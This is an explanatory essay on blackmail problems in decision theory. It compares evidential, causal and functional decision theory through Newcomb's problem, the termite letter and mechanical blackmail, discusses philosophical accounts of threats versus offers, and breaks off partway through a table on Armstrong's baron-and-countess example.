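# Blackmail problems in decision theory: whether to pay, and which causal model to decide by

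## The three decision theories and the causal graphs behind them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. Decision theorists test its rules on blackmail problems, which are imagined cases where someone receives a demand for money and must decide whether to pay. In some versions, the blackmailer will do harm if the victim refuses. In others, such as the termite letter (also called XOR blackmail), a true message makes paying evidence of a good outcome, although paying prevents no harm.

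The main theories in the discussion are evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Followers of all three try to maximise expected value, and they act alike in most everyday choices. They choose differently when some fact is correlated with the agent's act but isn't an effect of it. A blackmailer who can predict the victim's reply creates such a correlation.

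### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has had fun. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

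If she had used the same probability of passing for both acts, fun would have come out better whatever that probability was, since 5 is greater than 1 and −2 is greater than −8. But she would have been wrong to ignore the effect of her act on that probability. EDT and CDT both avoid this mistake. They disagree about cases where the probability of an event differs between the acts even though neither act affects the event.

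### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor (an agent that forecasts the chooser's act and behaves accordingly) put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Nothing the agent does now can change what the opaque box holds.

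A follower of EDT chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it isn't:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the follower of EDT takes one box. A follower of CDT chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot physically influence. The contents of the opaque box fall under that heading. Write p for the agent's probability that the million is inside, and use the same p for both acts:

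- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p. EDT and CDT disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, while two-boxing has the higher expected value under CDT at any accuracy.

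FDT is the newest of the three theories. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. A good predictor must have an accurate model of how the agent decides. An FDT agent therefore reasons that if its procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model probably did too, and the opaque box is probably full; if it outputs "both", the box is probably empty. The expected values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same as under EDT, so the agent takes one box.

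Two-boxers have a good argument, which is that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to get as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes, whatever the friend saw. One-boxers answer that people who take one box mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the more expensive ticket won't make anyone rich. On their view, the one-boxers had better options to choose from.

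Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policy-maker who could impose one decision theory on a whole population and wants the highest average payoff. Imposing CDT instead of EDT might make the predictor more likely to predict two-boxing. With the sums above, the population does better under CDT only if that rise in probability is smaller than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000. So EDT gives the higher average payoff if the predictor can detect the change in how people decide, and CDT does if the predictor relies only on traits like age and schooling. This answers a question about policy, but a two-boxer can still deny that someone already standing in front of the boxes faces the same question. Neal, who sides with CDT, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

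### Conditioning and intervening on a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. It makes the difference between evidence and influence easy to see, and three variables are enough. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, describes a parasite that makes people enjoy petting cats. Among people who pet a certain kitten, 20% carry the parasite; among those who leave it alone, 10% do. The kitten itself is sterile, so nobody can catch anything from it. With illness added as the third variable, the graph is:

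petting ← parasite → illness

No arrow leads from petting to illness. The two are correlated because they share a cause, a situation that statisticians call confounding.

We can ask about illness among people who pet the kitten by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning means learning that a person pets it and revising every belief this affects, including beliefs about causes. Here it raises the probability of the parasite to 20%. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" and gives the randomised trial as a real procedure that aims to do this. If a coin flip decided who petted the kitten, liking cats would not affect who did, and the parasite would be equally common among those who petted it and those who didn't.

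To make this a decision problem, suppose that half of all people pet the kitten, so that 15% of the population carry the parasite. Suppose also that every carrier falls ill and nobody else does, and that petting is worth 1 and illness −100.

| | Pet the kitten | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 1 − 0.20 × 100 = −19 | −0.10 × 100 = −10 |
| Intervening on the act | 1 − 0.15 × 100 = −14 | −0.15 × 100 = −15 |

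Conditioning favours leaving the kitten alone, while intervening favours petting it. Someone who has already noticed an inclination to pet might put the chance of infection at 20% instead of 15%. Under an intervention, that chance would still be the same for both acts, so petting would still be better by 1.

Most people find the second row more sensible here, because not petting the kitten avoids evidence of infection but doesn't change whether the person is infected. Cases like this did much to win support for CDT.

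### The three rules as formulas

Each theory now takes one line. Let V be the value of the outcome, E the expected value and x whatever the agent has observed. The vertical bar means "given". The expression do(…), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention. The agent picks the act a that makes the following quantity largest:

- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
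- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The EDT formula conditions on the act, while the CDT formula intervenes on it. Hitchcock (2016) traces this interventionist reading of CDT to 1994 work by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. In the FDT formula, P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for its graph, and FDT(P, G, x) for a variable representing the decision procedure's output given those inputs. FDT intervenes on that output, and the physical act follows from it.

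In Newcomb's problem, CDT and FDT intervene on different variables. In CDT's graph, the agent's predisposition has arrows to both the act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. Intervening on the act cuts its link with the predisposition, so the probability of a full box does not change. In FDT's graph, the output of the decision procedure replaces the predisposition, and intervening on it changes the act and the prediction together.

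In the kitten case, FDT agrees with CDT instead. The parasite contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so there is no arrow from the output of the decision procedure to the infection, and the agent may as well enjoy the kitten. Yudkowsky and Soares argue the same way about a similar case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but they consider that case badly confused and use others, including the termite letter, to press their objection to EDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue that EDT has the agent act on spurious correlations and that CDT has the agent ignore some correlations that matter. When everything correlated with the act is an effect of it, the three formulas give the same number.

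FDT has determined opponents, including Schwarz, who rejects it in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's article for a philosophy journal, and the editors turned it down.

### Physical and logical counterfactuals

The formulas use different kinds of "if". Yudkowsky illustrates one contrast with two familiar sentences. "If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, because Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is doubtful unless there was a second gunman. Conditioning uses the "if" in the first sentence. To assess the second, we keep the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, change the decision, and work out what follows.

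A physical counterfactual concerns what would have happened had the act been different and everything not physically caused by it stayed the same. A logical counterfactual concerns what would have happened had the agent's decision procedure given a different output. That output would then differ everywhere the procedure runs, and so would every accurate prediction of it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet it would be odd to imagine one correctly showing a different sum while the other still showed 7336.

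Their version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how the two readings differ. An agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. On the physical reading, the twin's choice stays fixed while the agent varies her own, so defecting always gains her $1,000. Two CDT agents therefore both defect and get $1,000 each. On the logical reading, the two choices vary together, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting.

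MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that the three theories also need different amounts of knowledge. Observing how similar agents fare can supply the probabilities for EDT. For CDT, one would want an experiment that assigns acts at random. FDT needs logical counterfactuals, and nobody has yet explained how to discover these from observation and experiment, though most people can see the intended answer in simple cases like the twins.

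### Policies and updateless choice

In blackmail, unlike in the ordinary Newcomb problem, the victim decides after receiving a message. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows why the order matters. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees the million and follows EDT or CDT takes both boxes, because the contents are certain and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

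A policy is a rule fixing what the agent does after each possible observation. Before anyone looks into the boxes, an agent can compare two of them, again with a predictor that is 99% accurate:

- Take both boxes whatever they hold: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000
- Take one box if both are full, and otherwise take both: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it makes an observation, then follows it. If it sees the million, it still leaves the $1,000, knowingly giving up a certain gain. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this loss because agents inclined to take the extra money will find the box empty 99 times in 100. FDT is updateless in this sense. The agent uses an observation to identify which output of its decision procedure it is now setting, but not to discard the possibility of an empty box.

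MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as combining two separable ideas, updateless choice and logical counterfactuals. An agent following an updateless version of CDT takes one box when the boxes are transparent, because its policy physically influences the prediction. The agent still defects against a twin, because neither twin's policy physically influences the other's.

They also explain why the forecast has to concern the response to one particular observation. If the predictor tried to forecast the act outright, an agent whose policy was to take one box exactly when the million was missing would prove every forecast wrong, so no accurate predictor could exist. A forecast of what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes avoids this problem, as does a forecast of what someone would do on receiving a blackmailer's letter.

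Blackmail cases raise two questions: whether to pay, and what would have happened if the victim had chosen differently. The harm might have followed, the demand might never have arrived, or only the victim's bank balance might have changed.

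## Telling a threat from an offer or a warning

Before deciding whether to pay, the recipient of a demand needs to know what would have happened without it. Suppose a stranger tells a homeowner, "Pay me $1,000 or you will lose $10,000." He might be a vandal who will smash her windows unless she pays, or a plumber who has noticed a burst pipe that she can't repair herself.

| | Vandal | Plumber |
|---|---|---|
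| She pays | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| She refuses | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| He never approaches her | $0 | −$10,000 |

Once the stranger has spoken, she can only pay or refuse, and those two rows are the same in both columns. The last row describes something that can no longer happen, but it still matters if he can predict her answer and approaches only people who will pay. In that case, a policy of refusing saves her $1,000 with the vandal and costs her $9,000 with the plumber.

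### The baseline

Philosophers call the situation in the last row the baseline. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than the baseline if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off than the baseline if they do. The same words can express either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

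In 1975 the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a test that ranks three outcomes for the recipient: complying, refusing and receiving no proposal. As Stevens describes the test in *Coercive Offers*, a proposal is a threat if receiving none would be best and refusing would be worst. It is an offer if complying is best and refusing leaves the recipient as well off as receiving no proposal. Steiner also allows for a "throffer", where complying is better than no proposal and refusing is worse. An example is promising someone $50 to mow a lawn and threatening to break their window if they decline.

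Stevens objects that people often make unattractive offers, so complying with an offer needn't be better than refusing it. The Encyclopedia's method avoids this difficulty by considering only the proposer's two possible actions and comparing the one the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber might hurt a passer-by or leave her alone. Injury is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their valuables, so he is making a threat. A travel agent might provide a holiday or not. Getting no holiday is no worse than what normally happens to people who don't pay for one, so the agent is making an offer, even if the price is absurd.

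### Nozick on coercion

Robert Nozick published his article "Coercion" in 1969, the same year as his discussion of Newcomb's problem. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls it the most important modern contribution to the subject. In the Encyclopedia's simplified version, a person P coerces another person Q into not doing an act A if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
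3. The claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about some consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

In a blackmail case, A is keeping the money. Under the last two conditions, a victim who refuses to pay has not been coerced. Neither has the man in Kiener's example who thinks a robber's gun is fake and hands over his wallet out of pity. Someone still deciding whether to pay therefore can't yet say whether this is coercion, but can already ask whether it is a threat.

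Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline it is compared with, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean likely or morally required, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick resolved the conflict by using the baseline that the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

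Michael Gorr replied that if the recipient's preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But most workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who proposes to fire shirkers would seem to be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer instead used a moral baseline, on which a threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights.

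Wertheimer's view works well for robbery but less easily for blackmail. Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, explains why with an example in which Busybody tells Philanderer, "Pay me $10,000, or I'll reveal your affairs to your wife." Busybody could lawfully tell her, and he could lawfully ask Philanderer for money, but combining the two is a crime. Kiener reports that some philosophers who favour a moral test have extended it to such cases by counting a proposal as illegitimate if it improperly connects a lawful act to a demand. This test may help a court, but Philanderer also needs to know what Busybody will do if he refuses.

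Harry Frankfurt's alternative, which the course handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) summarises, is to ask what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. On this "subtraction baseline", a merchant who raises his prices is only making a poorer offer. His customers are worse off than they expected to be, but no worse off than if he had never offered to sell them anything. Frankfurt allows an exception when the proposer has someone "in his power". A drug supplier who will sell to an addict only if the addict beats somebody up is making a threat, provided the addict badly needs the drug and can't readily get it elsewhere.

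Of these baselines, Frankfurt's is the most useful for decision theory, because it mostly concerns what would have happened rather than what anyone deserved. But we still have to decide how much of the proposer's conduct to remove. The daily beatings would continue without the slave owner's proposal but would stop without the owner. Similarly, a plumber who burst the pipe himself before knocking on the door is closer to the vandal than to an honest plumber. Katz makes this point about robbers, who take away their victims' chance to go on living and then offer to sell it back.

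### Warnings

A warning tells someone about a harm that the speaker would not bring about as a means of pressure. "One more step, and you are dead!" is a threat from a gunman and a warning from a hiker who has seen a loose rock overhead. The distinction is harder to draw when the speaker would cause the harm. The handout *Coercion: Nozick* (2026) describes four employers who each announce that they will close the business if the workers vote for a union:

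- The first would rather stay open, but has committed himself to closing in order to deter the workers. This is a threat.
- The second doesn't mind either way and makes the announcement as a deterrent. This is also a threat.
- The third really would prefer to close if the union won, but he announces it in order to influence the vote. Philosophers disagree about this one.
- The fourth would also prefer to close, and only wants the workers to know. This is a warning.

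Nozick would call the third announcement a warning, because this employer would close for some reason other than making a vote for the union less attractive. The difference matters to the workers in practice because a reputation for ignoring threats might discourage the first employer from making his commitment, but it wouldn't change the third employer's preference for closing.

Katz gives an example in which a blackmailer disguises a threat as a warning. Mildred wants to keep her rival Abigail away from an audition, and knows about Abigail's affairs. Threatening to tell Abigail's husband would be blackmail. Instead, Mildred posts him a letter about the affairs, then phones Abigail to tell her that it will arrive during the audition. Abigail can no longer persuade her not to send it, so she stays at home to intercept it. Mildred is only stating a fact when she calls, but she created that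 fact to control what Abigail did.

### Nesov's doubt about the concept

In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) questions whether blackmail is a feature of decision problems at all. He starts from a definition like the ones above, in which a blackmailer's decision leaves the victim with two options, both worse than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In trade, the default is worse than the options. But a victim who has received a demand knows that the default didn't happen, so Nesov asks why it should matter more than any other unreal situation, such as one in which somebody gives the victim $1,000. Without an answer, an agent has no way to refuse threats while still accepting trades, and a stranger's failure to blow up the agent's car looks like a gift.

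Nesov hypothesizes that the word "blackmail" expresses a verdict that one shouldn't cooperate. On this view, people's minds reach the verdict by steps they can't observe, and they experience it as a perception that someone is blackmailing them. If so, the maxim "don't respond to blackmail" gives little guidance, because the hard part is deciding which cases it covers.

Commenters who replied on the discussion forum LessWrong tried to define the default in several ways. One suggested that it is whatever requires no time, money or effort from the other party. Another pointed out that a man who enjoys blowing up cars can still blackmail their owners, even though he would be giving something up by leaving the cars alone. A third proposed asking what the other party would do if he thought that the victim couldn't respond to incentives. By this test, a passer-by who demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning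 child is blackmailing if he would otherwise have rescued the child for nothing, and trading if he would have walked on. The commenter noted the awkward consequence that people could make their threats look like offers by becoming crueller.

One commenter proposed a game-theoretic definition for games with only one Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. A player is "too pushy" if making a credible threat leaves him better off than in that equilibrium and the other player worse off. The commenter did not know how to handle games with several equilibria, such as bargaining games.

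The best reply distinguishes blackmail from trade without relying on a default. A proposal is blackmail if every option it gives you is worse for you than no proposal, and if you can commit to responses that would make proposing it a loss for the proposer too. You want a trade to go ahead, so you have to leave the proposer some profit, but you want blackmail never to begin. The absence of a proposal matters because it would be better for you, whether or not it is the default.

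Nesov answered that a victim can't choose to avoid blackmail that has already happened, just as a customer can't choose to get free internet access from the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Another commenter replied that a blackmailer loses something by blackmailing, so he has no reason to try it on people who won't pay, whereas an internet company has no reason to give free service to people who won't pay. This reply to the question about unreal situations seems right to me, since the last row of the table belongs in the analysis when the victim's policy affects how likely that row is.

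 Nesov's argument still shows that the payoffs left after a demand can't settle whether it is blackmail.

Nesov also tentatively defined blackmail as a case where the victim accepts a loss in the actual situation to make that situation less probable. A critic objected that this describes blackmailers too, since someone who commits to a ruinous nuclear strike if refused accepts a loss in one situation to make it less likely. Another commenter concluded that blackmail is a category people have created, with no fundamental role in decision theory.

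### What to settle before calculating

We can describe a case fully without deciding what to call it. Six facts matter most:

- **What happens if nobody makes a demand.** This separates the vandal from the plumber.
- **Who inflicts the harm.** A blackmailer can respond to the victim's answer, but a burst pipe can't.
- **What inflicting it costs him.** If it costs a lot, he may not go through with it.
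- **Whether he has already committed himself.** Mildred could have changed her mind before she posted the letter, but not afterwards.
- **What he knows about the victim's policy.** He may know nothing, guess from past behaviour or predict the answer almost perfectly.
- **Whether others are watching.** Payment may encourage other blackmailers, or the same one next month.

Busybody's demand is a threat if he would have kept quiet without it, because Philanderer's baseline is then a safe secret. If Busybody was about to tell the wife anyway, the demand is an offer of silence that Philanderer would not otherwise have had. Telling her takes only a phone call, but it also ends Busybody's chance of payment. Katz's story includes no commitment or prediction, so anyone calculating would have to add probabilities for both. Even if nobody else is watching, Busybody will learn whether Philanderer pays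 and will still know the secret afterwards.

A shopkeeper who raises the price of bread also says, in effect, "pay or go without". But he doesn't harm the customer by keeping the loaf, because without the shop the customer wouldn't have had it anyway. He also loses a sale. He usually sets one price for everybody and needs to know little about any single customer. If enough customers refuse, he may lower the price, so refusing can be useful in trade as well as in blackmail. But customers who want bread can't push the price so low that he would rather not sell.

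In the termite letter, a predictor known to be honest finds out whether a house has termites and forecasts whether its owner would pay on receiving a letter. The letter tells the owner that either the owner will pay $1,000 or the house already has termites, but not both. The predictor sends it only if it would be true. Before any letter arrives, there is a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. The predictor didn't put them there and won't remove them in return for payment, so the house would be in the same condition without a letter. Because the predictor has no harm to inflict, what it would lose by inflicting harm and whether it has committed to doing so are irrelevant. Its knowledge of the owner's policy matters a great deal, because that knowledge helps determine who receives a letter. Other owners may be watching, but what they learn won't affect whether their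 houses have termites.

The case is also called "XOR blackmail", after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky objects to the name because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. Nozick's third condition supports him, since the predictor doesn't propose to cause anything. The letter resembles a threat because an owner who believes it can infer, "If I don't pay, I have termites." That sentence uses the same kind of "if" as "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did." It is about what a refusal would reveal, whereas a robber's "if" is about what he would do if refused.

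Calling the letter blackmail makes little difference to the calculation, because the formulas for EDT, CDT and FDT contain no term for blackmail, and the terms they do contain stay the same whatever we call the letter. The name can still mislead an owner who applies the maxim against giving in to blackmail. The usual reason for that maxim is that refusal discourages threats, but refusal can't discourage termites. And if Nesov is right that "blackmail" expresses a verdict against paying, then calling the letter blackmail assumes that the owner shouldn't pay, which is what the decision theories disagree about.

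## Deciding whether to pay when the threat is real

In Katz's example of ordinary blackmail, Busybody demands $10,000 from Philanderer. Katz gives no other figures, so suppose that exposure would cost Philanderer $100,000. Suppose also that carrying out the threat would cost Busybody $30,000, because Philanderer would then have no secret left and could go to the police. In thousands of dollars, the demand d is 10, the harm to the victim h is 100, and the blackmailer's cost of carrying out the threat c is 30.

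### Credibility and commitment

Once Busybody has made his demand, things can end in three ways:

| | Philanderer | Busybody |
|---|---|---|
| Philanderer pays | −10 | +10 |
| He refuses and Busybody carries out the threat | −100 | −30 |
| He refuses and Busybody backs down | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting from the last move. If Philanderer refuses, Busybody must choose between losing 30 and losing nothing, so he backs down. Philanderer can foresee this, so he refuses. Busybody can foresee the refusal, so he has nothing to gain by making the demand. However large the harm h from exposure, the threat isn't credible as long as c is greater than zero and both men know it. A blackmailer who would enjoy doing the harm has a negative c, so his victim should believe the threat.

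In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) analysed a similar game, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably to carrying it out. He can put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down; if the forfeit were above 30, Busybody would lose less by carrying out the threat. He can leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do. Or he can appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

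Suppose Busybody has committed himself by leaving a letter with a friend, who will post it to Philanderer's wife on Friday unless the money arrives. Philanderer now loses 10 if he pays and 100 if he doesn't, so he does better to pay. The same is true for any victim of a committed blackmailer when d is less than h.

Philanderer may be unsure whether the friend exists. If he thinks there is a chance k that exposure will follow a refusal, he loses k × h on average by refusing, so he should pay if k is greater than d/h, which is 10%. Busybody may therefore get paid even if Philanderer is unsure that the threat is real. If there is also a chance m that the secret will come out after he pays, paying is worthwhile only when d is less than (k − m) × h. And if Busybody repeats the demand every year, ten payments will equal the loss from exposure.

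A committed blackmailer can demand more than 10, since Philanderer would rather pay 99 than lose 100. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on what makes extortion likely, notes that the payoffs are structured like those in bargaining over gains from trade. Both sides prefer some payment to the harm but must still agree on the amount. A victim known to pay whenever d is less than h has very little bargaining power.

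### Comparing policies

Commitment is risky for the blackmailer too, because he must bear the cost c if the victim refuses. If he thinks the victim will pay with probability q, he should expect to gain from threatening when q × d > (1 − q) × c. With a demand of 10 and a cost of 30, q must exceed 75%, so if Busybody expects more than one victim in four to refuse, and can't tell which, he should leave them all alone. With a demand of 99, he would need only about 23% of them to pay.

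An individual victim gets more protection if blackmailers can find out his policy. Suppose they threaten known payers with chance s and known refusers with chance r. Before any demand arrives, the average losses are:

- Policy of paying: s × d
- Policy of refusing: r × h

Refusing is better when r × h is less than s × d. If s is 50%, the payer loses 5 on average, so refusing is better only if r is below 5%. In general, when the harm is ten times the demand, refusing is better only if blackmailers threaten payers more than ten times as often as refusers. If blackmailers can't tell refusers from payers, a policy of refusing deters nobody, so r equals s, and the refuser loses 50 on average while the payer loses 5.

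These averages don't change the choice facing someone who has just received a committed threat. If r is 2%, refusers lose only 2 on average, but two in every hundred lose 100 each when they could have paid 10. Decision theorists disagree about whether those two should keep to the policy of refusing.

The decision theories needn't disagree when paying would lead to more demands. Refusing leaves Philanderer 90 worse off than paying once. But if paying would bring ten further demands of 10 each from people who would leave a refuser alone, refusing is better in the long run. Those demands would be physical effects of paying, so an agent following CDT would take them into account and refuse too.

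Governments that refuse to ransom hostages rely partly on this kind of deterrence, and the evidence for it is mixed. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimate that kidnappers' success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over 1978–2013. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, contrasts this with a 2015 report from West Point and a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages by the think tank New America. Neither found good evidence that kidnappers target the citizens of countries that pay. Many kidnappers take whoever is at hand, and some want publicity more than money. Refusal may also worsen the harm to hostages. According to New America, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from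 the European Union but only one in four Americans, though Jenkins thinks hostility to the United States may be part of the reason. *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, Insight Threat Intel's introduction to a study of West Africa, still calls it unproven that ransoms lead to more terrorism.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who, unlike Busybody, can commit herself and can predict perfectly who will pay. She holds information that incriminates both her and the victim, and has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. The program automatically sends the victim a letter, and she runs it if and only if she predicts that the victim would pay on receiving one.

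With these figures, d is $1,000, and h and c are each $1,000,000. By the formula for q, a blackmailer would need to be more than 99.9% sure of payment before taking the risk, so a blackmailer who couldn't predict how people would respond would find hardly anyone worth targeting.

Once the letter has arrived, an agent following CDT takes it as fixed that the program is running, compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. An agent following EDT compares the same losses and also pays, assuming the blackmailer has a tiny chance of predicting wrongly. If she couldn't be wrong, no one would ever receive the letter and refuse, so EDT would have nothing to condition on when evaluating refusal. The blackmailer can foresee that both agents will pay, so she sends letters to both. Before she makes her prediction, each agent would pay something for a binding commitment to refuse.

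An FDT agent sets the output of its decision procedure for the input "a letter has arrived". In its graph, an arrow leads from that output to the blackmailer's prediction, and another leads from the prediction to whether the program runs. If the output is "pay", the program runs and the agent loses $1,000, but if it is "refuse", the program never runs and the agent loses nothing. So the agent refuses, and the blackmailer, having predicted this, sends no letter.

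The case is harder when the predictor makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that 0.09% of the time, she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The FDT agent still refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the prediction was wrong. Among 10,000 such agents, nine will lose a million dollars each, or $9 million in total, while 10,000 payers would lose $10 million in total.

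The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that the FDT agent pays. The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent would pay, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average. The intended figure may have been 0.11%.

Mistakes also cost the blackmailer money. At the 0.09% rate, she loses $9 million for every 10,000 refusers she considers. Even if she recognises every payer, she needs at least 9,000 of them to cover that loss.

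An agent can refuse here without using logical counterfactuals. MacDermott and colleagues' updateless version of CDT also refuses if the blackmailer studied the agent after its policy was in place. The decision to pay or refuse depends on whether the agent chooses a policy as if no letter had arrived, or chooses an act given that one has.

### Schwarz's one-dollar demand

Schwarz thinks the agent should obviously take the letter's arrival as given. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if people found out, and you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. Under FDT, you should refuse because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

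He adds two conditions. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting your response but not infallible, so an FDT agent might end up in this position. And you are rationally certain that you'll never face anything similar again, so refusing won't discourage future blackmailers. The second condition rules out the argument from reputation that a CDT agent could use.

A commenter objected in 2022 that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that it might, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but replied that some blackmailer could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1. Both are right. To see how reliable that blackmailer would have to be, suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000 and that every known payer gets a demand. FDT then recommends refusing to pay $1 only if fewer than one in a million known refusers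 gets a demand. If the rate were one in 100,000, refusing would cost $10 on average, so FDT would recommend paying the $1. Schwarz's example stands because he can stipulate any accuracy, but no human blackmailer is likely to be that accurate.

Defenders of FDT usually reply that refusers are rarely threatened. One commenter went further and argued that the cases where FDT does worse are logically impossible, since a perfect predictor would never threaten a refuser. This is a good answer for a perfect predictor, but Schwarz meant his cases to involve fallible ones. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents across a whole population, but he denies that this is the right test of a decision theory. He would compare how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them, and anyone who already faces a blackmailer's demand does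 better by paying.

Schwarz already grants that refusers are rarely threatened, so that fact can't settle the argument. It shows that refusing is a good policy. To conclude that you should refuse the demand in front of you, we need the further premise that an act is rational whenever it belongs to the best policy. Followers of FDT accept that premise and followers of CDT don't, and Schwarz says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

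He also suggests a way to deter blackmailers without giving up CDT. In his example, Stormy has discovered Donald's indiscretion and considers demanding hush money. If Donald is proud enough to prefer taking Stormy down with him, then refusing has the best expected effects given that preference, and Stormy has no reason to try. In Philanderer's case, the pride would have to be worth more than 90, the difference between the harm and the demand. The commenter from 2022 complained that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy for achieving them. The complaint is fair if we are asking what Donald should do given the preferences he has. It matters less to someone designing an agent, who can choose its preferences too. The drawback of pride is that Donald will also refuse a blackmailer who threatens everybody regardless of their policy, even though paying would be cheaper.

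### The baron and the countess

So far the victim's policy has been in place before the blackmailer decides. Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* examines how a blackmailer can set his policy before the victim decides, using a model that Armstrong credits to Yudkowsky. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and wants hush money from her. If he revealed the affair, each of them would lose 100. The payment would move 10 from her to him.

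The baron can choose among four policies, which Armstrong calls tactics. For each, he works out how she would respond if she knew he had adopted it:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best response | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Stays silent | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
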